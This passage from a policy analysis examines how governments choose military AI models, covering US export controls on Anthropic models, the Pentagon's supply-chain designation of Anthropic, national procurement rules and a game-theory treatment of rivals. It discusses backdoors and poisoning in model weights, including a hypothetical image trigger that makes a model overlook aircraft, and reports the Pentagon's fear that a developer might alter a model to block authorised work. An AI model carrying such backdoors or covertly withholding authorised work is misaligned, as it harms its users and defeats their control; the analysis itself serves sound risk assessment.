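On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The first organisations to regain access were American. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide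 the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing's international members, so these allies had waited at least four days longer than the first American organisations.

Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 before the model came back. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. If the air-defence staff had tested Fable 5 in the week of its release, they would have had to test it again in July.

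### The Pentagon and its own supplier

Even a domestic supplier can have a dispute with its own country's armed forces. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. That September it insisted that they be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition by the company, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replied that it would not let private vendors dictate how it uses technology it has bought.

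On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes this label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite results.

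In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the first designation was "illegal and baseless", and that the government had made it to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the company's technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected it if asked.

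The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but in its view the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

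On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

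The majority's reasoning applies even more strongly to foreign buyers. A developer that keeps the weights can change what a model will do, and a customer has to consider that power even if the developer means well. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with the loss of a contract worth up to $200 million, but a medium-sized air force has much less leverage.

#### Allies who buy through contractors

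An ally could lose access to a model because of such a dispute without being involved in it. For example, the air-defence staff might buy planning software that runs on Claude from an American contractor that also supplies the Pentagon. The designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to look for indirect uses as well.

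The order does not cover the contractor's foreign sales. But maintaining two versions of the software is expensive, so the contractor might move every customer to a different model. The staff would then rely on a model they had never tested, perhaps one that refuses different questions. Their contract should therefore name the model inside the software and require notice before anyone replaces it.

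### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In Microsoft's case, unlike the two American ones, no government ordered the cut-off. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing a vast number of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft is a company and not a government, and like any company decides what to offer its customers.

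The cut-off covered only some storage and AI services and left Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel in place, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). The unit also had time to prepare. Within days of the newspaper report, it seems to have moved the data out of the Dutch data centre, and it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

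Unit 8200 could move its recordings because they were its own files. An air-defence staff using a closed model could also save its questions, past plans and test results, but the model would stay with the supplier. If the staff changed suppliers, it would have to start again with a model that behaves differently.

The American government was supporting Israel in the war at the time, but an American company still enforced its own rules. A state that uses a closed model therefore has to stay on good terms with both the supplier and the supplier's government. Using a model to place defensive batteries is less likely to offend a supplier than using it for mass surveillance, but the risk would grow if the staff later used the same model to choose targets.

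### China's plans for its strongest models

A state that runs open-weight models on its own machines is safe from all three kinds of cut-off, but it still depends on developers to release new ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that American models such as Mythos had made Beijing more eager to protect its own.

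On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control list. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls would cover the weights of models that pass certain thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that these include a size of at least two trillion weights, which Kimi K3 exceeds, and a place among the world's top ten. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on data that Beijing considers important to national security.

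The draft is milder than it first appears, because it exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for some open-source exports. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the draft is under discussion, but by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes the report of these registrations to a social media account linked to state television. The ministries took comments until 15 November, so the final rules may be looser or stricter.

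The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Washington had blocked access to a service in June, whereas Beijing proposes to control the weights and leave services open. Beijing's proposal is worse for the air-defence staff, because they could never send questions about radar cover to a Chinese company and so could use a Chinese model only by running its weights themselves.

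### Why a downloaded model keeps working but stops improving

A computer answers a question by combining the model's stored weights with numbers that represent the question, so it doesn't need to contact the developer. A government can forbid new downloads or outlaw the use of existing ones, but it cannot erase copies on machines outside its control. The staff can therefore run a downloaded model as long as they have working computers and someone to maintain the software.

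An abandoned model, however, no longer receives the developer's improvements. It has no information about new weapons or units unless the staff supply it, and nobody fixes newly discovered weaknesses for them. Anthropic added its filter to Fable 5 within three weeks of the June order. A staff with an abandoned model would have to build such a filter themselves, and they might never hear of the weakness.

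The abandoned model also falls behind newer ones. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could handle doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, a model that equalled the leader when its supplier stopped releasing weights could handle tasks only about 23 per cent as long as the new leader's after one year (2^(−12/5.7)), and about 5 per cent as long after two.

An abandoned model used for air-defence planning would still propose sound positions against the threats covered in its training, but a rival might use a newer model to look for gaps in those plans. Planning staff could slow the model's decline by training it further on their own exercises.

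### Building a model or bargaining for access

The June order pushed several governments towards building their own models. The European Commission said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes plans by a group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, for the UK's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

If such a model had existed in June, its users could have kept working, though a model a year behind would have found fewer software flaws than Mythos 5. A state can't build one after losing access, since training takes far longer than the nineteen days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

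A state that builds its own model still depends on Washington, which has also restricted chip exports. Installed chips keep running, as downloaded weights do, so a chip embargo would do little damage at first. It would hurt when the state needed more machines for its next model. A domestic model therefore protects well against a cut-off of a few weeks, but less well against one that lasts for years.

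The Pentagon's experience shows that a domestic developer that keeps the weights can restrict how the armed forces use them, and that a court may take months to settle the dispute. A defence ministry that pays for a domestic model should therefore also take delivery of the weights and secure the right to alter them.

#### The Australian argument

A country can also try to make itself so useful to the supplier's country that nobody there wants to cut it off. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* (2026) recommends this for Australia. American developers need places to build data centres, and Australia has land, renewable energy, stable politics and distance from enemy missiles. If it trains American models on its soil, the article argues, "the Americans need us as much as we need them". The article also recommends that Australia remind Washington of its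 value as an ally, and work with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada in case the first two steps fail.

Australia builds parts for the F-35 fighter, so America's F-35s depend partly on Australian factories. Data centres could create a similar mutual interest over many years. Australia's signals agency got access to Mythos by negotiating for it.

The June order challenges the argument that being useful protects access. Washington did not exempt its closest intelligence partners, or even the foreign engineers who helped build the models. Leverage works only if officials consider it before they decide, and Commerce issued the order three days after the models' release without consulting other departments. An Australian data centre would not have helped, because the order also required a licence to send the models to any destination abroad.

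Leverage may be more useful after a cut-off, when officials decide who regains access first. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a framework for "trusted partners", according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But RUSI writes that they did not discuss the order itself and reached no firm result.

Promises of access are also weak as long as officials can change the list of approved users at any time. After meeting technology companies at that summit, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, but his administration was still defending the supply-chain designation in court five months later. A state with something to offer should therefore ask for more than a promise, ideally a copy of the weights on its own machines. A developer of closed models would be reluctant to hand one over and would probably need an export licence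 to do so.

The Strategist article itself raises a deeper problem with the argument. It compares the newest models to superweapons and asks why a country would share those with anyone. If Washington comes to see the models that way, no number of data centres may be enough to secure access. The Australian approach therefore works best for models just behind the most advanced ones, which Washington has less reason to guard.

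Few other states have as much land and energy to offer. The medium-sized state in the air-defence example could bargain, but it would still need a fallback.

### From a few cases to a probability

The June order shows that a friendly government can cut off a leading model without warning. Using it to estimate w, the chance of losing access when it matters, is much harder.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or about 5 per cent of a year. If a raid were equally likely on any day of that year, the chance of it falling within those 19 days would be roughly 5 per cent. But an average based on one event is very uncertain, and news reports are a biased sample because journalists report dramatic cut-offs and ignore years of uninterrupted service. They may also miss small restrictions that neither side wants to publicise.

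Raids also happen during wars rather than on random days. If the supplier's government supports the state's war, it has good reason to keep the model running, although the June order affected allies over a matter that had nothing to do with them. If it opposes the war, it now knows that it can end access with one letter. No government in these cases withdrew a model to stop a customer's war or kept one running to help the customer win, so the cases provide almost no evidence about either situation.

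The staff may not need a precise estimate of the chance of withdrawal. With the values used earlier, a 1 per cent chance of compromise and a working fallback, the trusted domestic model is the better choice only if the chance of withdrawal is above 40 per cent. Without a fallback, the threshold drops to 16 per cent. A staff that expects to fight beside its ally can reasonably assume the chance is below 16 per cent. If the state might have to fight a war that its ally opposes, the chance could well be above 40 per cent, and the foreign ministry can judge that better than the engineers.

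## What governments have chosen and what their rules say

Governments have little more public evidence about backdoors and cut-offs than the air-defence staff do, but they still have to buy something. Their purchases give some idea of how worried they are, though judging this requires knowing what they gave up as well as what they chose. Suppose a government faces the choice in the earlier example and, purely for security, picks the trusted model worth 80 over the foreign one worth 100. It must then put the foreign model's chance of compromise at 5 per cent or more. If the trusted model is worth 98, the same choice shows only that the government puts that chance at 0.5 per cent or more.

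### Ukraine

Ukraine is at war and relies on foreign suppliers, so it has a strong reason to fear losing access to a model. In July 2026, Reuters' *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* reported that the country would favour AI it can run on its own servers, for government services, businesses and the armed forces. Ukraine would limit products that stay under the provider's control, such as the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the digital ministry, said the American order that cut off two Anthropic models in June had reinforced the policy.

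Kyslyi said that a model's origin is not the decisive criterion, and that "there are no restrictions" if the vendor lets Ukraine run the model on Ukrainian machines. Ukraine is working with the phone company Kyivstar to develop a national model based on Google's open-weight Gemma. It planned to release the model in autumn 2026 for government, business and military use. Although the model is domestic, it inherits whatever is in the weights of its foreign base.

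According to Kyslyi, Ukraine gave up little capability. The ministry compared several open-weight models, and he said that Gemma and Mistral's models matched closed ones on many performance tests. He gave no scores, and he had reason to defend his ministry's choice. CAISI's comparisons show that models can score almost equally on easy tests and still differ greatly on hard ones. Ukraine's model may therefore be almost as good as a stronger one at explaining how to renew a passport but fall much further behind when helping to plan an operation.

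Ukraine still uses a closed model where it sees less risk. The assistant in Diia, the government's app for citizens, runs on Google's Gemini through servers in the European Union. Google doesn't charge for it. Because the ministry does not control the model, it removes personal data from each question before sending it. Kyslyi called the arrangement "interim". Air-defence officers could not protect their data this way, because the model would need the positions of their batteries and radars to advise them on where to put the batteries.

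#### Are Chinese models acceptable?

Kyslyi's statement about origin seems to conflict with earlier reports that Ukraine had rejected Chinese models. Ukraine may have softened its position, or it may have no formal rule about origin while the officials who draw up the shortlist leave Chinese models out.

The shortlist fits the second explanation better. Kyslyi named Gemma, Mistral's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which come from the United States and France. He named no Chinese model, although Chinese companies lead in open-weight releases. His list may have been incomplete, and he did not say that Ukraine had tested and rejected Qwen or Kimi. But if the shortlist is typical, a model's origin matters little to Ukraine only when the model comes from a friendly country. Kyslyi's remark that a model is "essentially a commodity" would then apply to Google's and Mistral's models, but not necessarily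 to DeepSeek's.

Self-hosting mainly protects against a supplier withdrawing access to its model. Ukraine has good reason to put that risk first, because Russia, the rival most likely to exploit a backdoor in Ukraine's model, does not control Google's training. Russia could still try to plant text on websites where Google or Kyivstar will collect training data, and running the model in Kyiv would not prevent that.

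### France

France has a domestic developer, Mistral, whose models are good enough for much of its armed forces' work. The Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in March 2025 that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral. A three-year framework agreement followed that December. According to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, AMIAD will oversee the agreement, and the forces will use Mistral's tools for staff work, operational decisions and handling data.

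The agreement also covers public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The Atomic Energy Commission designs France's nuclear warheads, so it has secrets that France would not want to send to any foreign company.

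Neither side has published a figure for the capability France gives up. Woodward and Rogoyski's index suggests a real gap, but it should matter least in office work. According to RSIS, the ministry launched GenIAI in late 2024 on its secure internal network for translation, summarising documents and administrative tasks. More than 100,000 people have used it. If French staff would lose only 2 points on such tasks by avoiding the strongest foreign model, even a slight worry about security would justify avoiding it.

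Operational decisions are a harder test of France's preference, because a weaker model may be a much greater disadvantage there. France is trying to narrow the gap with stronger foreign models. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text. The company says one purpose of the work is France's technological independence.

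France accepts foreign products at some layers of its military AI. Its military supercomputer, ASGARD, began operating in September 2025. The American company Hewlett-Packard designed it, and its chips come from Nvidia. The French company Orange manages the software, and RSIS reports that France fully controls how the machine operates. The ministry acknowledges the dependence on American hardware. It plans to apply strict data-security standards to foreign suppliers for now and to help build a European hardware industry in the long run.

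France accepts a moderate loss of capability to get technology from a trusted source, but uses foreign products where the loss would be prohibitive. No French company makes chips comparable to Nvidia's, so France would lose most of its computing power if it refused them. By refusing an American language model, it gives up only some quality.

### Germany and Switzerland

Germany's reasoning was similar, though its decision concerned data-analysis software rather than a language model. The country's armed forces are building a private cloud for data processing and AI. In April 2026 Digital Today, citing another outlet, reported that the armed forces had left the American company Palantir off the list of candidates. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads their cyber branch, said the problem was how the system operates, not how well it performs. He objected to outside personnel, particularly people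 linked to Palantir, helping to run it, and said he could not imagine giving a private American company access to national databases.

Germany still uses analysis that NATO and some member states produce with Palantir's Maven platform, but it will not open its own databases. This protects its secrets, though a faulty analysis from Maven could still mislead a German commander. One of the three remaining candidates is French, so Germany did not require a German supplier. It planned to test all three in the summer and sign a contract by the end of the year.

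Switzerland also wants to keep classified information in-house. Swissinfo's *Swiss defence firm RUAG to rely entirely on Swiss AI* describes LLARA, a conversational tool from RUAG, the company that maintains the army's equipment. RUAG plans to fit it with a model from Giotto.AI, a start-up in Lausanne. The model is small enough to run without an internet connection. Major General Simon Müller, head of the army's cyber command, said the forces need to master both hardware and models because they cannot expose classified information to a cloud service or a public model.

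His argument supports self-hosting, but does not by itself support a Swiss model, because the army could also host a foreign open-weight model. Swissinfo describes Giotto.AI's model as able to compete with American and Chinese ones in international rankings. If it were also competitive on the army's own tasks, Switzerland would give up nothing by choosing it, but Woodward and Rogoyski's index makes this doubtful. The army could find out by testing it and a foreign model on the same isolated machine.

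### The United States

American developers make the strongest models, so the United States can ban Chinese ones with little harm to most of its forces. In December 2025 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets rules and spending limits for the Pentagon. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, deals with foreign AI and treats DeepSeek very differently from other Chinese developers.

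| Developer | Rule for the Pentagon | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 per cent of | Remove the models and exclude them | R1, V4 Pro |
| Other AI companies that are based in a covered nation, are under its unmitigated control or influence, or appear on certain US government lists | Consider excluding the models of any that the Secretary of Defense finds to be a national security risk | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
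| Everyone else | No restriction under this section | Gemma, Mistral Small |

The covered nations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary had 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's models and to "consider" wider guidance, but he did not have to issue that guidance. Contractors may not use DeepSeek's models to perform Pentagon contracts, but the section does not stop them from using the models for other customers. The ban extends to contractors' use of Kimi K3 only if the Secretary issues the wider guidance.

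Several summaries present the ban as much wider than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as a prohibition on AI from all the covered nations. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes it in much the same way. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a note by another law firm, Freshfields, lists both groups of companies under "Covered AI", a term the act uses only for DeepSeek, High Flyer and its affiliates.

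Companies may still act as if the broad reading were correct. Freshfields warns that contractors should expect to have to certify compliance, and that a false certificate could bring a lawsuit for defrauding the government. A contractor that uses Qwen to sort spare parts might therefore drop it to be safe, even without any guidance from the Secretary. The Pentagon would then lose access to some useful products that no one had judged a risk.

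The outright ban is poor evidence of how much capability the Pentagon would give up for security. DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones, so users with access to those lose little. A wider ban would take more capability from units that need their own copy of a model's weights, because some other Chinese models have outscored the American open-weight model gpt-oss. The Secretary has the discretion to take that difference into account, whether or not Congress had it in mind.

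#### The waivers

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, and for evaluation, training or testing that national security requires. Those exceptions make sense, since the Pentagon can't study a Chinese model's weaknesses without running it. He can also waive it for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities, and for "mission critical functions".

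The waiver for critical functions is surprising because a compromised model is likely to do the most harm there, and greater harm lowers the break-even probability.

There is a case for the waiver when no trusted model can do the job. Suppose the banned model is worth 100 for an urgent task and the alternative is worth nothing. With harm at 1,900, as for the warning system, the break-even probability rises from 1 to 5 per cent, because 100 / (100 + 1,900) = 0.05. An official deciding on a waiver should therefore ask what else could do the work, as well as how important the work is. The section requires the Secretary to take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, but sets no minimum.

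#### Models built on a banned base

Section 1532 does not clearly settle whether an American contractor could legally sell the Pentagon a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further on army manuals and renamed. The ban covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Congress did not define "successor", and Freshfields notes that its reach could raise complex questions.

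On a narrow reading, a successor is a later model from DeepSeek itself, such as V4 Pro after R1. The contractor's version would then be legal, because an American company developed it. This reading fits the grammar best, since "developed by" applies to both the successor and the original.

On a broader reading, the product would still contain AI that DeepSeek developed, because R1's weights came from DeepSeek and the contractor has only adjusted them. This reading suits the law's purpose better, since a backdoor in R1 could well survive the contractor's training. A contractor that wants to be safe should follow it until a court or the Pentagon settles the matter.

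Judging a model by its developer is also difficult when a Chinese company modifies an American model. DeepSeek, for example, has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained further on answers from R1. Section 1532 bans them because DeepSeek developed them, although most of their training took place in the United States. The ban makes sense for security because DeepSeek was the last to alter the weights and could have added a backdoor. But the act treats each model as having a single developer, although the risk depends on everyone who has shaped the weights.

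Similar wording appears in related rules. Section 6604 of the same act requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek or its successors from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill that would cover the whole government, calls for a list of AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary". Neither phrase makes clear how to treat a model that an American company has built on a Chinese one.

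#### Speed as the other priority

On 9 January 2026, weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo with a different emphasis. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its statements that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a model does what its users intend. Lawfare reports that the memo also calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI adoption.

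President Trump's memorandum of 5 June went further in the same direction by giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The deadline fell in early October.

The checks that Congress ordered will take longer. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. A model that entered service in October 2026 could therefore operate for about fifteen months before its assessment was due. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users, and ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

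Section 1513 of the act orders a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and deliberate tampering. When the Pentagon applies the framework to contractors, it has to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risks. The comparison resembles the one in the break-even formula, but Congress gave no figures for either side. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed, and they urge Congress to check that it takes the risks seriously.

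The United States has less trouble than the air-defence staff would in both adopting models quickly and controlling where they come from, because the Pentagon can adopt a new American model within weeks and still avoid Chinese developers. Moving fast is more dangerous when a product contains a base model that nobody has traced, because reviewers in a hurry are likely to check the company that sells the product and miss the company that trained the base model. American developers are not guaranteed acceptance either, since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

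#### The 2027 act

Congress has not yet agreed on the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill a week earlier. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the act's future as uncertain on 17 November, after the midterm elections. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and defence spending at the same time.

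The bills contain measures to speed up the adoption of AI and to manage its risks. The version the House Armed Services Committee approved in June would create a framework for faster security approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses.

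Two other proposals would make it easier to discover a foreign base model. The Senate's bill would require contractors that use AI to submit a machine-readable "AI bill of materials" before winning a contract and to report changes within 48 hours, according to PRIA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends including the predecessor model in its own voluntary list. If the Senate's list has to include it too, the Pentagon would learn when a product with an American name was built from R1 or Qwen.

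The House adopted an amendment that would make operationally critical contractors report, within 72 hours, any software on certain networks that Chinese entities made or are "linked to". The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes the amendment in one sentence, and the final text may be narrower. But "linked to" is broader than "developed by", and could include an American model built on a Chinese base model. Disclosure would burden a contractor much less than a ban, and would give the Pentagon a record of how often such base models turn up.

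### China

Chinese military researchers have used an American model. In June 2024, six researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a model for military questions. They built it by further training an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 military dialogues. They claimed that it outperformed models about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

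Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said it had not authorised the use of its model for ChatBIT, but it could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded. ChatBIT is therefore a small example of a rival's open-weight model remaining available against its developer's wishes.

Later reports mostly concern Chinese models. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. That October, Reuters reported on a review of that year's tenders from Chinese military bodies. About a dozen of the tenders reviewed named DeepSeek, and one named Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders show what military buyers asked for, but not whether suppliers delivered it or whether it worked.

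A buyer who cared only about capability would probably have made the same change, so it does not necessarily show a growing preference for domestic models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was much stronger than the Llama model behind ChatBIT. The best American closed models were not an alternative, because their developers do not offer them in China. From 2025, therefore, the models that Chinese forces could trust most were also among the best they could run themselves.

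The clearest evidence that Chinese forces prefer domestic models would be a case in which they refused a plainly better foreign open-weight model. ChatBIT suggests the opposite, since its makers chose Llama when Chinese open-weight models, including early versions of Qwen, already existed. But researchers testing an idea risk little if their base model has a flaw, so they may have used Llama in an experiment that their generals would never have allowed near a weapon. Nationality cannot explain the preference for DeepSeek over Qwen in the tenders, since both are Chinese.

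### South Korea's test of a domestic model

South Korea has had to decide how much foreign material a domestic model may contain. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national model and required them to develop it independently. The contest was civilian, but a defence ministry that wants a domestic model has to make the same decision.

In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, accused one of the teams, Upstage, of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. He pointed to one small group of weights that looked almost the same in both. Upstage showed records of its training from the beginning at a public session. Other engineers found that these weights also look alike in unrelated models, and the accuser apologised.

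Upstage could clear itself because it had kept its training records. A defence ministry should require any developer of a domestic model to keep such records and let inspectors see them. The episode also shows that tests comparing only the finished weights can mislead. Two models may resemble each other in one part because of the way most developers build them, and an inspector who treated that resemblance as proof of copying would reject an honest supplier.

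A second dispute involved a component that really was Chinese. The entry from Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, used part of Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver acknowledged this and said it had developed the core of the model itself. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver, although its entry had one of the four highest scores. The ministry reasoned that a team may use open-source designs but must start with fresh weights and train them itself.

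For security, this is a better rule than asking which company sold the model, because a backdoor is in the weights. Naver's borrowed component handled only images, but an image can contain the trigger for a backdoor. If the air-defence staff's model read satellite pictures through such a component, a pattern painted on a hangar roof might make it overlook the aircraft inside. But the rule does not protect against poisoned training data.

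Ukraine's national model, built from Google's weights, and EdgeRunner's military model, built from Mistral's, would both fail the South Korean test because neither was trained from scratch. But Section 1532 does not require this and restricts only certain developers, so it restricts neither model. A minister who announces a domestic model may therefore mean that local engineers trained every weight, or only that a local company made the last changes. Until the minister explains which, the announcement is little help in estimating qD, the domestic model's chance of compromise.

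Dropping Naver is unusually clear evidence that a government would give up some capability for provenance. It probably gave up little, though, because the three other high-scoring teams stayed in the contest.

### Other reasons for the same choices

South Korea and France also want successful AI industries, so they would have some reason to back domestic developers even if foreign models carried no risk. RSIS writes that France hopes to sell military AI to countries that do not want to depend on Washington or Beijing, and business from its own forces helps Mistral become such a supplier. Suppose a government gives up 20 points of capability but values the benefit to its industry at 15. Security then has to account for only the other 5. With harm at 300, the choice implies that the government puts the foreign model's chance of compromise at 1.25 per cent or more, rather than 5 per cent or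 more.

Price can lead a government to choose a foreign model. Ukraine uses Gemini in its app partly because Google provides it free. A poor country may likewise build on a foreign base model because it can't afford to train its own from scratch, rather than because it trusts the foreign one.

According to Digital Today, Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told American diplomats to lobby against foreign laws that keep data under national control. An ally may buy an American model to please the US government, or refuse one to please its own voters.

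Governments also keep much of what they do secret. They announce agreements with national champions but rarely publish how the winning model scored against the one they rejected, and a classified unit may use a different model from the one the ministry promotes. Outsiders also can't tell from a ban how many waivers officials have granted.

A government might also have secret evidence about a particular model. If its intelligence service had found a backdoor, the government might stop using the model without saying why, to avoid revealing how it knew. To outsiders, that would look the same as a decision based on general distrust. The air-defence staff would therefore learn more by asking an allied intelligence service what it knows about a model than by copying the ally's list of approved suppliers.

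## When a rival can exploit either choice

The break-even formula treats the chance of compromise as fixed, whichever model the staff choose. But a rival that expects them to field a foreign model has a reason to compromise it, which raises that chance. If the rival expects the weaker domestic model, it can instead spend its money on better jammers, more aircraft or a stronger planning model, and the domestic model's weakness then does the state more harm.

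Most writing on national AI leaves out the rival's reaction. *Sovereign AI* treats the choice as a problem for a single planner. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes a strategic adversary, but only in a diagram of causes and effects, without numbers. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, can put numbers on the rival's reaction.

### A game with two choices on each side

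Suppose the rival can either hide a compromise in the foreign model or invest in outmatching the state's forces, but not both. The table shows the state's payoffs, which are invented and use a different scale from the earlier examples.

| The state fields | Rival has prepared a hidden compromise | Rival has invested in outmatching the state |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model | −50 | 100 |
| Domestic model | 60 | 20 |

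The foreign model does best against a rival that has spent its money on ordinary strength, and worst against one that has compromised the model. The domestic model does well if the rival has wasted its effort compromising the foreign model, which the state isn't using. If the rival has invested in strength instead, the domestic model helps only a little.

No pair of choices is stable. If the rival expects the state to use the foreign model, it prepares to compromise that model. A state that foresees this switches to the domestic model, so the rival invests in strength instead, and then the state would prefer the foreign model again.

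The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the state gains the rival loses. For such games, RAND's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), an early primer on game theory, recommends making the least you can win as large as possible, whatever the opponent does. Here the state can do that by choosing at random with the right odds. If it fields the foreign model with probability p, it can expect

−50p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 110p against a compromise, and

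100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p against superior strength.

A higher p lowers the first result and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. They are equal when 190p = 40, so p is about 21 per cent and the state can expect about 36.8 whatever the rival does. The same calculation for the rival gives a 42 per cent chance of preparing the compromise, which limits the state's expected result to 36.8.

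If the domestic model were worth 50 instead of 20 against a stronger rival, the foreign model's share would fall to about 6 per cent and the state could expect 53.1. If the domestic model were worth 60 or more, the state should always field it.

### What secrecy is worth

If the rival sees the state's choice before preparing, it responds to the foreign model by compromising it and to the domestic model with superior strength. The state then gets −50 with the foreign model or 20 with the domestic one, so it chooses the domestic model. Keeping the choice secret raises the state's payoff to 36.8, a gain of about 16.8.

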